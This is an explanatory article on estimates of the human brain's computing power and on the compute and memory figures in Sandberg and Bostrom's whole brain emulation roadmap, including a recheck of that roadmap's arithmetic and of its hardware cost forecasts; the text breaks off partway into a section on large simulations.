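# Estimating the computing power of the human brain and of brain emulation

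## What an estimate of the brain's computing power measures

Estimates of the brain's computing power express what a human brain does in arithmetic operations per second, the unit engineers use for computers. The mathematician John von Neumann published an early one in 1958. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used theirs to forecast when computer hardware would match the human brain. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten billion or more, partly because much about the brain is still unknown and partly because the people making them are answering different questions. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and found no consensus.

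### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. It has a main body, branching extensions called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that sends them. The axon splits at its end, and each branch meets another cell across a narrow gap, at a junction called a synapse. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. At a synapse, the spike can release chemicals that cross the gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The expected size of that change is the synapse's weight. Weights change with the history of activity in both neurons, and much of learning seems to happen this way.

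The brain has other signaling channels, including chemicals that diffuse through whole regions, direct electrical contacts between cells, and signals from glia, the non-neuronal cells that are about as numerous as neurons. Carlsmith thinks it plausible, though far from clear, that modeling all of these would take little computing power compared with modeling the spikes.

For decades the usual count of neurons was 100 billion, but Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, could find no study behind that figure. The newer figure of 86 billion comes from a small 2009 study in which a group led by Suzana Herculano-Houzel broke down four male brains into suspensions of cell nuclei and counted those from neurons. Goriely takes the standard deviation of the four counts, 8.1 billion, divides it by the square root of four, and multiplies by 3.182, the factor for a 95% confidence interval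 with so few data points. This gives a margin of 13 billion either way, so the interval for the average is 73 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the gap. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends 86 billion and stresses how difficult such work on human brains is after death. The disagreement hardly matters for computing estimates, because 61 to 99 billion is a range of less than a factor of two and every other number in these calculations is less certain.

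Synapses are harder to count, because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. In *Scale of the Human Brain*, the research group AI Impacts starts from about 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. (10^14 is a one followed by fourteen zeros, and each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude.) The neocortex fills about 80 percent of the brain's volume and uses about 44 percent of its energy. The whole brain would have 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if their number is proportional to volume, or 2.3 times as many if it is proportional to energy use, which gives a total of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14. Carlsmith allows a wider range, 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron.

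Few neurons are close to that average. Most are granule cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with only a handful of synapses each, while the cerebellum's Purkinje cells have up to 200,000. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, reports that only 16 billion neurons, 19 percent of the total, are in the cerebral cortex, which nevertheless holds a large share of the synapses. An estimate that multiplies the computing power needed per cortical neuron by 86 billion will therefore be too high.

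Published estimates go furthest wrong on firing rates. Some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second, but the average is much lower. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, by AI Impacts, gives an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, based mainly on the brain's energy use. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. AI Impacts extends his figure to the whole brain by assuming that energy use rises with both volume and firing rate. Since the cortex has 80 percent of the brain's volume but uses only 44 percent of its energy, the rest of the brain must have a higher firing rate, and the average for the whole brain comes to 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.44, or 0.29 spikes per second.

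Direct recordings give higher firing rates than the energy argument. Katlowitz (2025) recorded from patients during brain surgery and found averages of 1.6 spikes per second in the hippocampus and 2.5 in the temporal cortex. However, some of those signals combined several neurons, and electrodes tend to pick up the neurons that fire. AI Impacts interprets the literature as showing that around 90 percent of neurons are too quiet for such experiments to detect, so recorded averages are roughly ten times too high. That correction lowers the surgical figures to 0.16 and 0.25, which is close to the energy-based estimate, though neither method is precise enough to justify such close agreement. Carlsmith gives most weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, although the experts he consulted tended to assume 1 to 10.

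Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the firing rate gives the number of spikes through synapses, which is the total number of spikes arriving at synapses each second. Using Carlsmith's ranges, this is between 10^13 and 10^15. Many published estimates multiply this number by an assumed number of computing operations per spike arrival.

### What FLOP/s counts and what it leaves out

Estimates usually count floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, some digits multiplied by a power of two, and one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. "FLOP" measures a total amount of arithmetic and "FLOP/s" a rate, and 10^15 FLOP/s is one PFLOP/s. Carlsmith listed a V100, an Nvidia chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, at roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku,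 a project that cost about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10^17. Precision also varies. A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, but Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for a synapse, since most estimates of the information in a synaptic weight come to a few bits.

Chip makers normally advertise a chip's peak rate, which it would reach only if all its arithmetic units were always busy. Programs run slower than this, often because memory cannot supply data fast enough. Suppose a chip can perform 10^14 FLOP/s and fetch 10^12 bytes a second from memory. A program that needs a new byte from memory for every operation will run at 10^12 FLOP/s, one percent of the peak, and faster arithmetic units would not speed it up. A simple model of synapses comes close to this case because each weight is used in one addition when a spike arrives and then not again until the next spike.

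Memory capacity can also limit a simulation. Carlsmith recounts that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, running a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights. His program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step, the interval at which a simulation recomputes its state, using more arithmetic to save memory. AI Impacts points out in *Brain performance in TEPS* that communication is a bigger problem in larger computers, because the number of processors grows in proportion to the computer's size, but the number of connections needed among them grows faster.

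Carlsmith avoids these problems by assuming enough memory and bandwidth to keep all the FLOP/s in use, so a requirement of 10^15 FLOP/s means that a machine must achieve 10^15 in practice. He warns that we can't tell from such a figure which actual machines would be good enough.

### Copying a brain, matching it, and training a match

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain in software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning the brain in detail and building from the scan a model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom call this an emulation rather than a simulation because it reproduces the brain's internal causal workings as well as its outward results. The word comes from programs that let one computer run another's software. Such an emulator imitates the other machine's processor and memory but ignores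 the electronics of the components, which matter only through their effect on the stored information. Nobody knows which details of a brain can be ignored in the same way, and the computing power needed depends very heavily on the answer. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail. Their working hypothesis is that the builders would need a complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but would not have to understand how the whole brain produces thought.

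Task equivalence is a weaker standard than emulation. A machine has to do the tasks that a brain does, as well and as fast, by any internal method. Carlsmith's examples include reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week and solving a complex software problem within an hour. He counts only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't matter whether the machine is conscious or is the same person as a particular human. An emulation that ran at full speed would also meet this standard, so the computing power it needs is enough for task equivalence. But a machine that matches the brain's performance may be nothing like a copy and may need much less computing power.

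Studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough without showing that it is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks could replace the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. Paul Christiano, a technical advisor to the project, expected that on at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, studying the brain also provides evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim. He also avoids speaking of the FLOP/s "equivalent" to the brain, because the phrase does not identify a single number unless one specifies how brain-like the machine must be, or whether engineers must have a realistic way of finding its software.

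Developing software for current AI is mostly a matter of training, which requires its own computation. Running compute is the FLOP/s needed to operate a finished system, and training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself during training. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 560 years to play that many. An emulation would avoid most of this training because the scanned brain has already done its learning. Without such a scan, someone could have a computer with the brain's full running compute and still lack the software to do what the brain does.

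### Kurzweil's multiplication

Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, gives the best-known calculation of this kind:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per connection per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

Reading the result as FLOP/s requires assuming that each calculation takes one FLOP. This assumption is a fourth factor with the value one, and all four factors can vary.

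| Factor | Kurzweil's value | Range in later sources | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 6.1 to 9.9 × 10^10 | × 0.6 to × 1 |
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | × 1 to × 10 |
| Events per connection per second | 200 | 0.1 to 2 | ÷ 2,000 to ÷ 100 |
| FLOP per event | 1 (implied) | 1 to 1,000 | × 1 to × 1,000 |

The 200 is the weak point if it stands for an average firing rate, because AI Impacts treats even 100 as a high upper bound on that average. It seems to be a maximum instead. In a 2005 book, which Carlsmith quotes, Kurzweil derived a similar total from a "reset time" of five milliseconds, and a connection that takes five milliseconds to reset can act at most 200 times a second. Replacing only the 200 with an estimated average firing rate lowers the total from 2 × 10^16 to somewhere between 10^13 and 2 × 10^14.

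However, 200 updates a second per synapse is exactly right for a simulation that updates every synapse every five milliseconds, whether or not a spike has arrived. With a time step of one millisecond, a common choice, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second. Totals for the same brain can therefore differ by a factor of thousands, depending on whether the program updates synapses that have received no spike. Carlsmith regards these wasted updates as an engineering problem and leaves them out of his main estimate.

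The number of FLOP per event is harder to settle than the rate of events. A low estimate is one FLOP, since a spike can be modeled as adding the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. But the effect of a real spike rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate, counted 40 FLOP for that alone. In 2005, Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions within the dendrites, which gave an upper figure of 10^19 calculations per second. Neuroscientists don't yet know which of these details affect what a brain can do. They cannot record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they cannot check how much a simple model of the cell leaves out.

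The product is 6 × 10^12 with every factor at the bottom of its range and 2 × 10^18 with every factor at the top. Kurzweil's answer falls between these, but partly by luck, because he assumed a firing rate at least a hundred times too high, which can offset a number of operations per event that may be much too low.

The other main calculations change these factors or avoid them. Sandberg and Bostrom's table gives the computing power needed to copy a brain at each level of detail. Carlsmith counts neural signals with the same form of multiplication as Kurzweil, but he uses lower firing rates and adds allowances for learning and for working out when each neuron fires. He gets a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the computing power that would be enough to match the brain's performance. Moravec and the engineer Eric Drexler also estimate what performance requires, but they start with tasks that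 machines already do, such as the retina's early processing of images. They then scale up from the part of the brain that does the same task. The brain's energy budget may limit its operations per second, and measuring the traffic between its neurons lets researchers compare it with computers on communication instead of arithmetic. None of these calculations includes the computation needed for training, which forecasters have to add before they can estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

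## Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation table

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap contains the main estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain. It grew out of a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute held at Oxford University on 26 and 27 May 2007, where specialists in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing, nanotechnology and neurobiology discussed the technical requirements for emulating a human brain. The roadmap combines a paper that the participants had received with the additions they suggested, and Sandberg and Bostrom call it a first draft. Two tables near the end give estimates of the memory and processing power an emulation would need at each level of detail.

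### What counts as an emulation

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom put their distinction between emulation and simulation into mathematical form. Let x(t) be the brain's state at time t, including every voltage and synaptic weight that matters, and let I be its inputs. One rule, f, produces the next state, and another, g, produces the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the brain if it produces nearly the same outputs when it starts in nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if it also has the same update rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

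A strict reading of this would probably exclude every model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing until two runs have little in common. The weaker standard suggested in the footnote therefore requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. An emulation that met this standard would drift away from the original, but no further than the original might have drifted with different noise.

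Noise also limits how precisely an emulation has to store its numbers. Electrical recordings from brain tissue fluctuate by millivolts over a background noise of tens of microvolts, so the signal is at most a few hundred times larger than the noise. One byte can distinguish 256 values, so the single byte per variable used in most of the roadmap's memory estimates seems reasonable, at least for voltages.

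Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguish degrees of success. A modest success would be a model with the basic activity of any human brain, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one would show the full range of human behaviour and be able to learn. The highest degree they consider, an "individual brain emulation", would resemble the scanned brain more than any other brain and would keep most of its memories and skills. They don't examine whether an emulation would be conscious or the same person as the original.

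### Scale separation

Brain emulation depends on the assumption that, somewhere between the whole brain and its atoms, there is a scale below which finer detail stops mattering to behaviour. This is an example of scale separation, in which processes differ enough in size or speed that the large, slow ones can become independent of the details of the small, fast ones. A laser beam arises from the interaction of atoms with an oscillating field, but physicists can model the beam accurately without following each atom. In turbulent water, by contrast, nobody can predict the large-scale flow without modelling the smallest eddies too.

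Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might have such a gap. A simple description of how signals and weights change might replace the detailed chemistry at the synapse. A model might also track concentrations inside the cell instead of individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could ignore single neurons and include only minicolumns, the small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. They think that treating the brain as a collection of atoms would probably work, but would take an enormous amount of computation.

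If there were no gap between scales, a model at any practical scale would miss influences from smaller scales, and whole brain emulation would be infeasible. There is some evidence that small causes in the brain can have large effects. A 2008 experiment showed that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision. But this is mainly a reason to include every neuron in the model, and it doesn't show that the model must include the molecules inside each neuron.

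Sandberg and Bostrom expect researchers to learn how much detail an emulation needs by trial and error, emulating small neural systems at several resolutions and comparing each emulation with the living original. Researchers could also use a very detailed model as a reference and simplify it step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably.

### Eleven levels of detail

The levels are adapted from a list that workshop participant John Fiala presented. Higher numbers mean more detail, and from level 5 on, each level includes everything in the one before it.

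Level 1 describes the brain as perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules that process information the way a classic AI program does. Level 2 has about 100,000 brain regions, connected in a pattern that all humans share. These models would need little computing power but would be very hard to write, because somebody would have to understand what each part does. More detailed models need less of this understanding, since the behaviour of a membrane or a molecule is easier to work out than the function of a brain region. Sandberg and Bostrom give no FLOP/s figure for Level 1 or Level 2.

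Level 3 represents groups of neurons by their average activity. This would be enough if neurons communicated only through their firing rates, and there is evidence that some do. However, people recognise what they see faster than the brain could average many spikes, and some synapses strengthen or weaken according to which of two spikes came first, to within five milliseconds.

Level 4 models individual neurons and their spikes, with a changing state for every synapse. It is the first level to include the wiring of a particular person's brain. Level 5, electrophysiology, adds the electrical state of each part of a neuron, including its ion channels and the currents through them. The argument for including this detail is that a neuron's shape affects when it fires, and that signals can interact within the dendrites in ways that make one cell behave like a small network.

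Levels 6 to 8 add chemistry. Level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the small molecules of metabolism. Such chemical signals can switch a network from one firing pattern to another and affect mood and learning. Level 7 also tracks proteins and gene activity, on which long-lasting changes in synapses depend. Level 8 adds the different states that groups of proteins can take. About 200 chemical species take part in changing a synapse's strength, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that much of this chemistry may consist of duplicate mechanisms for a few basic functions that a simpler model could perform.

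Level 9 includes where the protein groups are in the cell, and level 10 tracks single molecules. Some parts of a synapse contain so few molecules of a given type that chance encounters between them can affect the outcome, though a model might need only the statistics of these encounters. Level 11 adds quantum interactions, which a few physicists have proposed play a role in thought. But the roadmap cites calculations that quantum states in neurons would break down within 10^-13 seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than ordinary neural activity.

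### From levels to FLOP/s

The processing table uses the same formula at each level:

entities × FLOP per entity per time step × time steps per second = FLOP/s

An entity is whatever the program has to update, such as a connection, a segment of a neuron or the concentration of one chemical in one place. The results are for an emulation that runs at the speed of a living brain.

| Level | Entities | FLOP per entity | Time steps per second | FLOP/s as printed | Memory (terabytes) |
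|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, with 10^16 variables | 10^3 per compartment per millisecond | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^18 variables | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7. Proteins | 10^19 variables | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
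| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^20 variables | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9. Locations of complexes | 10^21 variables | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 |

At level 3, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^8 groups of about 1,000 neurons each, with 10^13 connections among the groups. A group's activity is averaged over time, so a hundred updates a second are enough, and each connection takes one FLOP per update. That makes 10^13 × 1 × 10^2, or 10^15 FLOP/s. Each connection also takes five bytes of memory: three to identify where it goes, one for its weight and one for an extra variable. The total is 5 × 10^13 bytes, or 50 terabytes.

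Level 4 has 10^11 neurons with 10,000 connections each, or 10^15 connections in total. The time step shrinks to one millisecond because the timing of single spikes now matters. The roadmap recommends a resolution finer than 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds, so one millisecond is fairly coarse. At 10 FLOP per connection, the product is 10^15 × 10 × 10^3, or 10^19 FLOP/s, but the printed result is 10^18. Memory is eight bytes per connection, or 8,000 terabytes.

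Level 5 requires dividing each neuron into compartments, segments short enough to have roughly the same voltage throughout. A voltage at one point in a dendrite fades with distance, typically over a few millimetres, and modellers usually make compartments a tenth to a twentieth of that length. Where dendrites branch heavily, compartments have to be much shorter, about 10 micrometres or less. Sandberg and Bostrom use the number of synapses as a rough guide and assume 10^4 compartments per neuron, or 10^15 in all. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the simulation needs 10^4 steps a second. If each compartment takes 10^3 FLOP per step, the simulation needs 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOP/s. Storing ten one-byte variables for each compartment takes 10,000 terabytes.

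The supercomputer Fugaku runs at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the printed processing figures are equivalent to two or three such machines for level 4, 25,000 for level 5 and 25 million for level 6. The printed memory figures rise much more slowly at first, increasing by only a quarter from level 4 to level 5, while the processing requirement increases 10,000-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore consider processing the more serious obstacle.

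### Checking the arithmetic

Multiplying out the inputs again reproduces the memory figures in the two tables and the processing figures for level 3 and levels 6 to 10. The processing figures for levels 4 and 5, two of the three levels that most workshop participants favoured, do not match their inputs.

At level 4, the printed figure of 10^18 is a tenth of what its inputs give. It would be correct with 10^14 connections instead of 10^15, or with one FLOP per connection instead of ten. Carlsmith's range for the number of synapses includes 10^14, so 10^18 isn't an unreasonable result.

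Level 5 has a problem with units. The table gives 10^3 FLOP per compartment per millisecond, so 10^15 compartments should require 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^3, or 10^21 FLOP/s. The printed 10^22 is correct only if the 10^3 FLOP applies to each step of a tenth of a millisecond. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) is the original source of these figures and counts the operations in eleven neuron models. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of four equations for how ion channels produce a spike, requires the most, at 120 FLOP per step of a tenth of a millisecond, or 1,200 per millisecond. Each step therefore takes about 10^2 FLOP, and the better figure for level 5 is 10^21 FLOP/s.

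An appendix to the roadmap has the same calculation with a larger error. In the last row of a table of brain estimates, Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments and by 1,200 FLOP to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But Izhikevich's figure of 1,200 FLOP is for one millisecond, so the row appears to omit a factor of 1,000. Including it gives 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which agrees well with the corrected level 5 figure. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) converts Izhikevich's figure to 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s for one neuron, which supports this reading.

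The memory figure in that row has a much larger error. Fourteen bytes for each of 10^15 compartments is 1.12 × 10^17 bits, but the printed figure is 1.12 × 10^28. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still quotes 1.12 × 10^28 bits as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

The arithmetic for levels 6 to 9 is correct, but some of the inputs are doubtful. The number of compartments rises from 10^15 at level 5 to 10^16 at level 6, with no stated reason. Since 10^16 is the number of variables at level 5, someone may have copied the wrong number. The table also allows a thousand FLOP for a whole compartment at level 5, but the same amount for a single chemical from level 6 on. With 10^15 compartments and about 30 FLOP per variable per step (the Hodgkin-Huxley model's 120 divided among its four equations), 100 metabolites per compartment would need 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s instead of 10^25. This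 may be too low, because a chemical that takes part in many reactions could need more than 30 FLOP to update.

At levels 6 to 8, the program recalculates every concentration 10,000 times a second. Some reactions in neurons are fast enough to justify this, but Sandberg and Bostrom note elsewhere that gene activity changes over minutes or hours and wouldn't need such short time steps. Updating the slow chemicals less often would save a great deal of computation.

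Similar savings are possible at level 4, where the table assumes an update of every connection every millisecond, including those that no spike has reached. The roadmap also contains a formula, from Brette and colleagues, for a program that updates neurons at every step but processes a connection only when a spike arrives:

cost per second = (update cost × neurons ÷ time step) + (spike cost × firing rate × neurons × synapses per neuron)

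This estimate assumes 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses per neuron, one spike per second per neuron, a time step of one millisecond and 10 FLOP per update. Updating every neuron at each time step then takes 10^15 FLOP/s, and updating synapses only when a spike arrives takes 10^16 FLOP/s. The total is about 10^16 FLOP/s, which is a hundredth of the figure printed in the table for the same level and a thousandth of the figure that the table's own inputs give. This method only works for models in which the program can calculate everything that happened at a synapse since the last spike in a single update.

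None of this worried Sandberg and Bostrom much. They call their inputs debatable order-of-magnitude estimates, and they calculate that a tenfold change would shift their forecast dates by only about five years. Their lack of concern is reasonable for levels 4 and 5, but not for the factor of 1,000 in the appendix, which makes a detailed electrical model of every neuron appear to need as little computing power as a network of simple spiking neurons.

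### Which level the workshop expected

In an informal poll, the consensus among participants seemed to be that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two people were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, although later ones could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought that level 4 is the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that level 6 or deeper is probably necessary to include everything that ion channels, chemical messengers and chance events at synapses contribute to the brain's computing. Other participants put the minimum for an individual brain at level 5.

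In the processing table, the consensus spans 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a factor of ten million. The group was small, with thirteen participants thanked by name, and Sandberg and Bostrom report no experiment that would favour one level over its neighbours. Even so, a later forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute samples the required level from a distribution centred near detailed electrophysiology, with the workshop consensus given as the reason.

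Specialists were still divided when Sandberg co-chaired another workshop sixteen years later. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), Michael Andregg of the computing company Fathom Radiant argued that emulation may be easier than people assume if it only has to reproduce the brain's circuits. Renaud Jolivet, a neuroscientist at Maastricht University, objected that earlier speakers had ignored glia, and said nobody has good models of what these cells compute. Barry Bentley presented recordings from the roundworm *C. elegans*. Only about 1 percent of the neuron pairs with correlated activity had a synapse between them.

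Bentley took this as a sign that neurons influence each other through chemicals that spread outside synapses. If he's right, a level 4 model would leave out something important even in a very small nervous system. But two neurons can also be correlated because a third one drives both, or through a chain of synapses, so the 1 percent figure alone doesn't show how much signalling takes place outside synapses. Such chemical signalling would take little computation to model if it is slow and affects whole regions at once.

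### What the estimates leave out

Early emulations may need more detail than mature ones, because until researchers know which details matter, the safest course is to include as many as possible and remove the unnecessary ones later. Sandberg and Bostrom say they are mainly concerned with the first emulation rather than the eventual best one. If the two participants who mentioned levels 8 and 9 are right, the printed figures imply that the first emulation would need 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s and its successors 10^18 to 10^22, which is five to twelve orders of magnitude less.

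Each estimate in the table also assumes the same level of detail for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom say earlier in the roadmap that an emulation could be more detailed in some parts than in others. If only a tenth of the brain needed level 6 and the rest needed level 5, the total would be about 10^24 FLOP/s, a tenth of the figure for level 6 everywhere.

A simpler neuron model could reduce the totals further. Izhikevich proposed a two-variable model that needs 13 FLOP per millisecond, about a ninetieth of what Hodgkin-Huxley needs, and reported that it can produce all twenty firing behaviours he listed. Sandberg and Bostrom take this as a sign that savings of two orders of magnitude may be possible. Later work makes that less likely. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how small the time steps have to be for accurate results,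 and concluded that the two models need about the same amount of computation. Izhikevich had chosen his time steps for reasonable accuracy, and the size of the saving seems to depend heavily on how much accuracy one requires.

Some omitted details would increase an emulation's computing requirements if they had to be included. The roadmap lists possible complications with a rough judgment of how likely each is to matter. Changes in a synapse's strength over tens of milliseconds or more are "very likely" to be necessary, and would add one to three variables per synapse. Glia might need to be modelled in as much detail as neurons, which would raise memory at least tenfold but processing by less, because glia are slow. Electrical fields that spread between neighbouring cells might also matter. Modelling them would need only about 10 terabytes of memory, but as much processing as a detailed model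 of every neuron and glial cell.

An emulation also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a complete body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and an environment that convinces all the senses several times as much. They leave both out of the table because the brain would need so much more. That assumption is safe from level 4 upwards, but at level 3, where the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, the body and its environment could need nearly as much.

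### Copying a brain and building an intelligence

Critics of such estimates object that copying the brain's mechanisms takes much more computing power than intelligence does. Many of the brain's details may exist to keep cells alive or to work around the limits of biological parts, and an engineer who understood what a brain region does could write a program that does the same thing with far less computation. Kurzweil drew this distinction in 2005. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that his upper figure of 10^19 calculations per second was for emulating the brain, and that he thought 10^16 would be enough for machines that perform the functions of each brain region.

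The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to what Sandberg and Bostrom were estimating, which was the computing power needed to copy a particular brain, with that person's memories and skills. An engineered substitute for the visual cortex might work just as well and still be useless for this purpose if it didn't respond as the original did. They say that a functional understanding of the brain could probably produce artificial intelligence by another route. Some later authors explicitly separate the two questions. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), for example, uses 10^16 FLOP/s as a rough unit for comparing computers with brains, and warns that this is not a claim about what would reproduce a human mind.

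The critics have a point against reading the table as a list of hardware requirements for human-level AI. The 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP/s for level 5 is at best an upper limit, and even that assumes a level 5 emulation would work, which depends on the unanswered question of scale separation.

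## How the roadmap's figures have held up

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when computers would be powerful enough for each level of emulation. They assumed that the price of computing would keep falling at its historical rate, and worked out the years in which $1 million and $1 billion would buy the processing power in their table. Eighteen years later, those dates can be tested against the prices of real machines. Several research groups have also run very large brain simulations, which help check the FLOP/s figures.

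### The forecast dates

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends, in which processing power per dollar had grown tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers and every 6.4 years for commodity (mass-produced) computers. A budget a thousand times larger has the same effect as three tenfold improvements, so for a $1 billion project they subtracted 11.1 years at the supercomputer rate or 19.1 years at the commodity rate.

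| Level | FLOP/s as printed | $1 million, supercomputer trend | $1 million, commodity trend | $1 billion, supercomputer trend | $1 billion, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 | 2022 | 2049 |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 | 2033 | 2068 |

The supercomputer trend was wrong from the start. It implies that $1 billion would have bought 10^18 FLOP/s in 2008. But a footnote to the same table gives the speed of Roadrunner, that year's record-breaking supercomputer at Los Alamos, as 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 600 times less. The trend would have been right only if Roadrunner had cost less than $2 million.

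The commodity trend has been much more accurate, even for supercomputers. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark in 2022. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* gives $600 million as a typical cost for supercomputers of this class. The commodity trend implies that this sum would buy 10^18 FLOP/s in 2024, while the supercomputer trend implies 2009. For Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, the commodity trend implies 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, close to the actual 4 × 10^17. If that trend continues, $1 billion will buy the 10^21 FLOP/s of the corrected level 5 figure in about 2042.

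These are speeds for double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64-bit numbers. AI chips run much faster with shorter numbers. Colossus, a cluster built by the AI company xAI, had 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and a theoretical peak of over 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. That is nearly 60 times the speed of El Capitan, an American supercomputer that does 1.74 × 10^18 in double precision. If an H100 costs $30,000, $1 million buys about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, some twenty times what the commodity trend implies for 2024. Even if prices have since fallen at the faster of the two rates, $1 million in 2026 buys only about 10^17, a tenth of what the supercomputer trend implied for 2019.

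Sandberg and Bostrom noted that emulation could become several orders of magnitude cheaper if it could run on mass-market graphics chips, from which today's AI chips descend. It is less clear whether emulation can run in 16-bit arithmetic. A 16-bit floating-point number holds about three significant digits. In a simulation that advances by a tenth of a millisecond at a time, a slowly changing variable may change too little in one step to affect those digits, and the change would be lost to rounding. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assumes 16-bit arithmetic when it estimates processing needs but 32-bit variables when it estimates memory.

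Memory has turned out to be a bigger obstacle than the roadmap suggested. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that memory per dollar would grow tenfold every 4.8 years, so that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4 by 2019. El Capitan exceeds the roadmap's printed level 4 figure for processing power but has only 5,400 terabytes of memory, about two-thirds of what level 4 needs. It has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. Data transfer speeds have improved even more slowly. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes about 4 years for processing speed, 10 for memory bandwidth and 14 for bandwidth between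 chips.

### What large simulations have cost

Simulations of brain-sized networks usually use integrate-and-fire neurons. Each neuron is a single voltage that rises or falls with incoming spikes, leaks back towards a resting value, and resets when the neuron fires. These simulations are roughly at level 4 of the roadmap, though they often leave out changes in the synapses. The main exception among the largest runs is a 2025 model of the mouse cortex on Fugaku. It divides each neuron into many compartments and is close to level 5.

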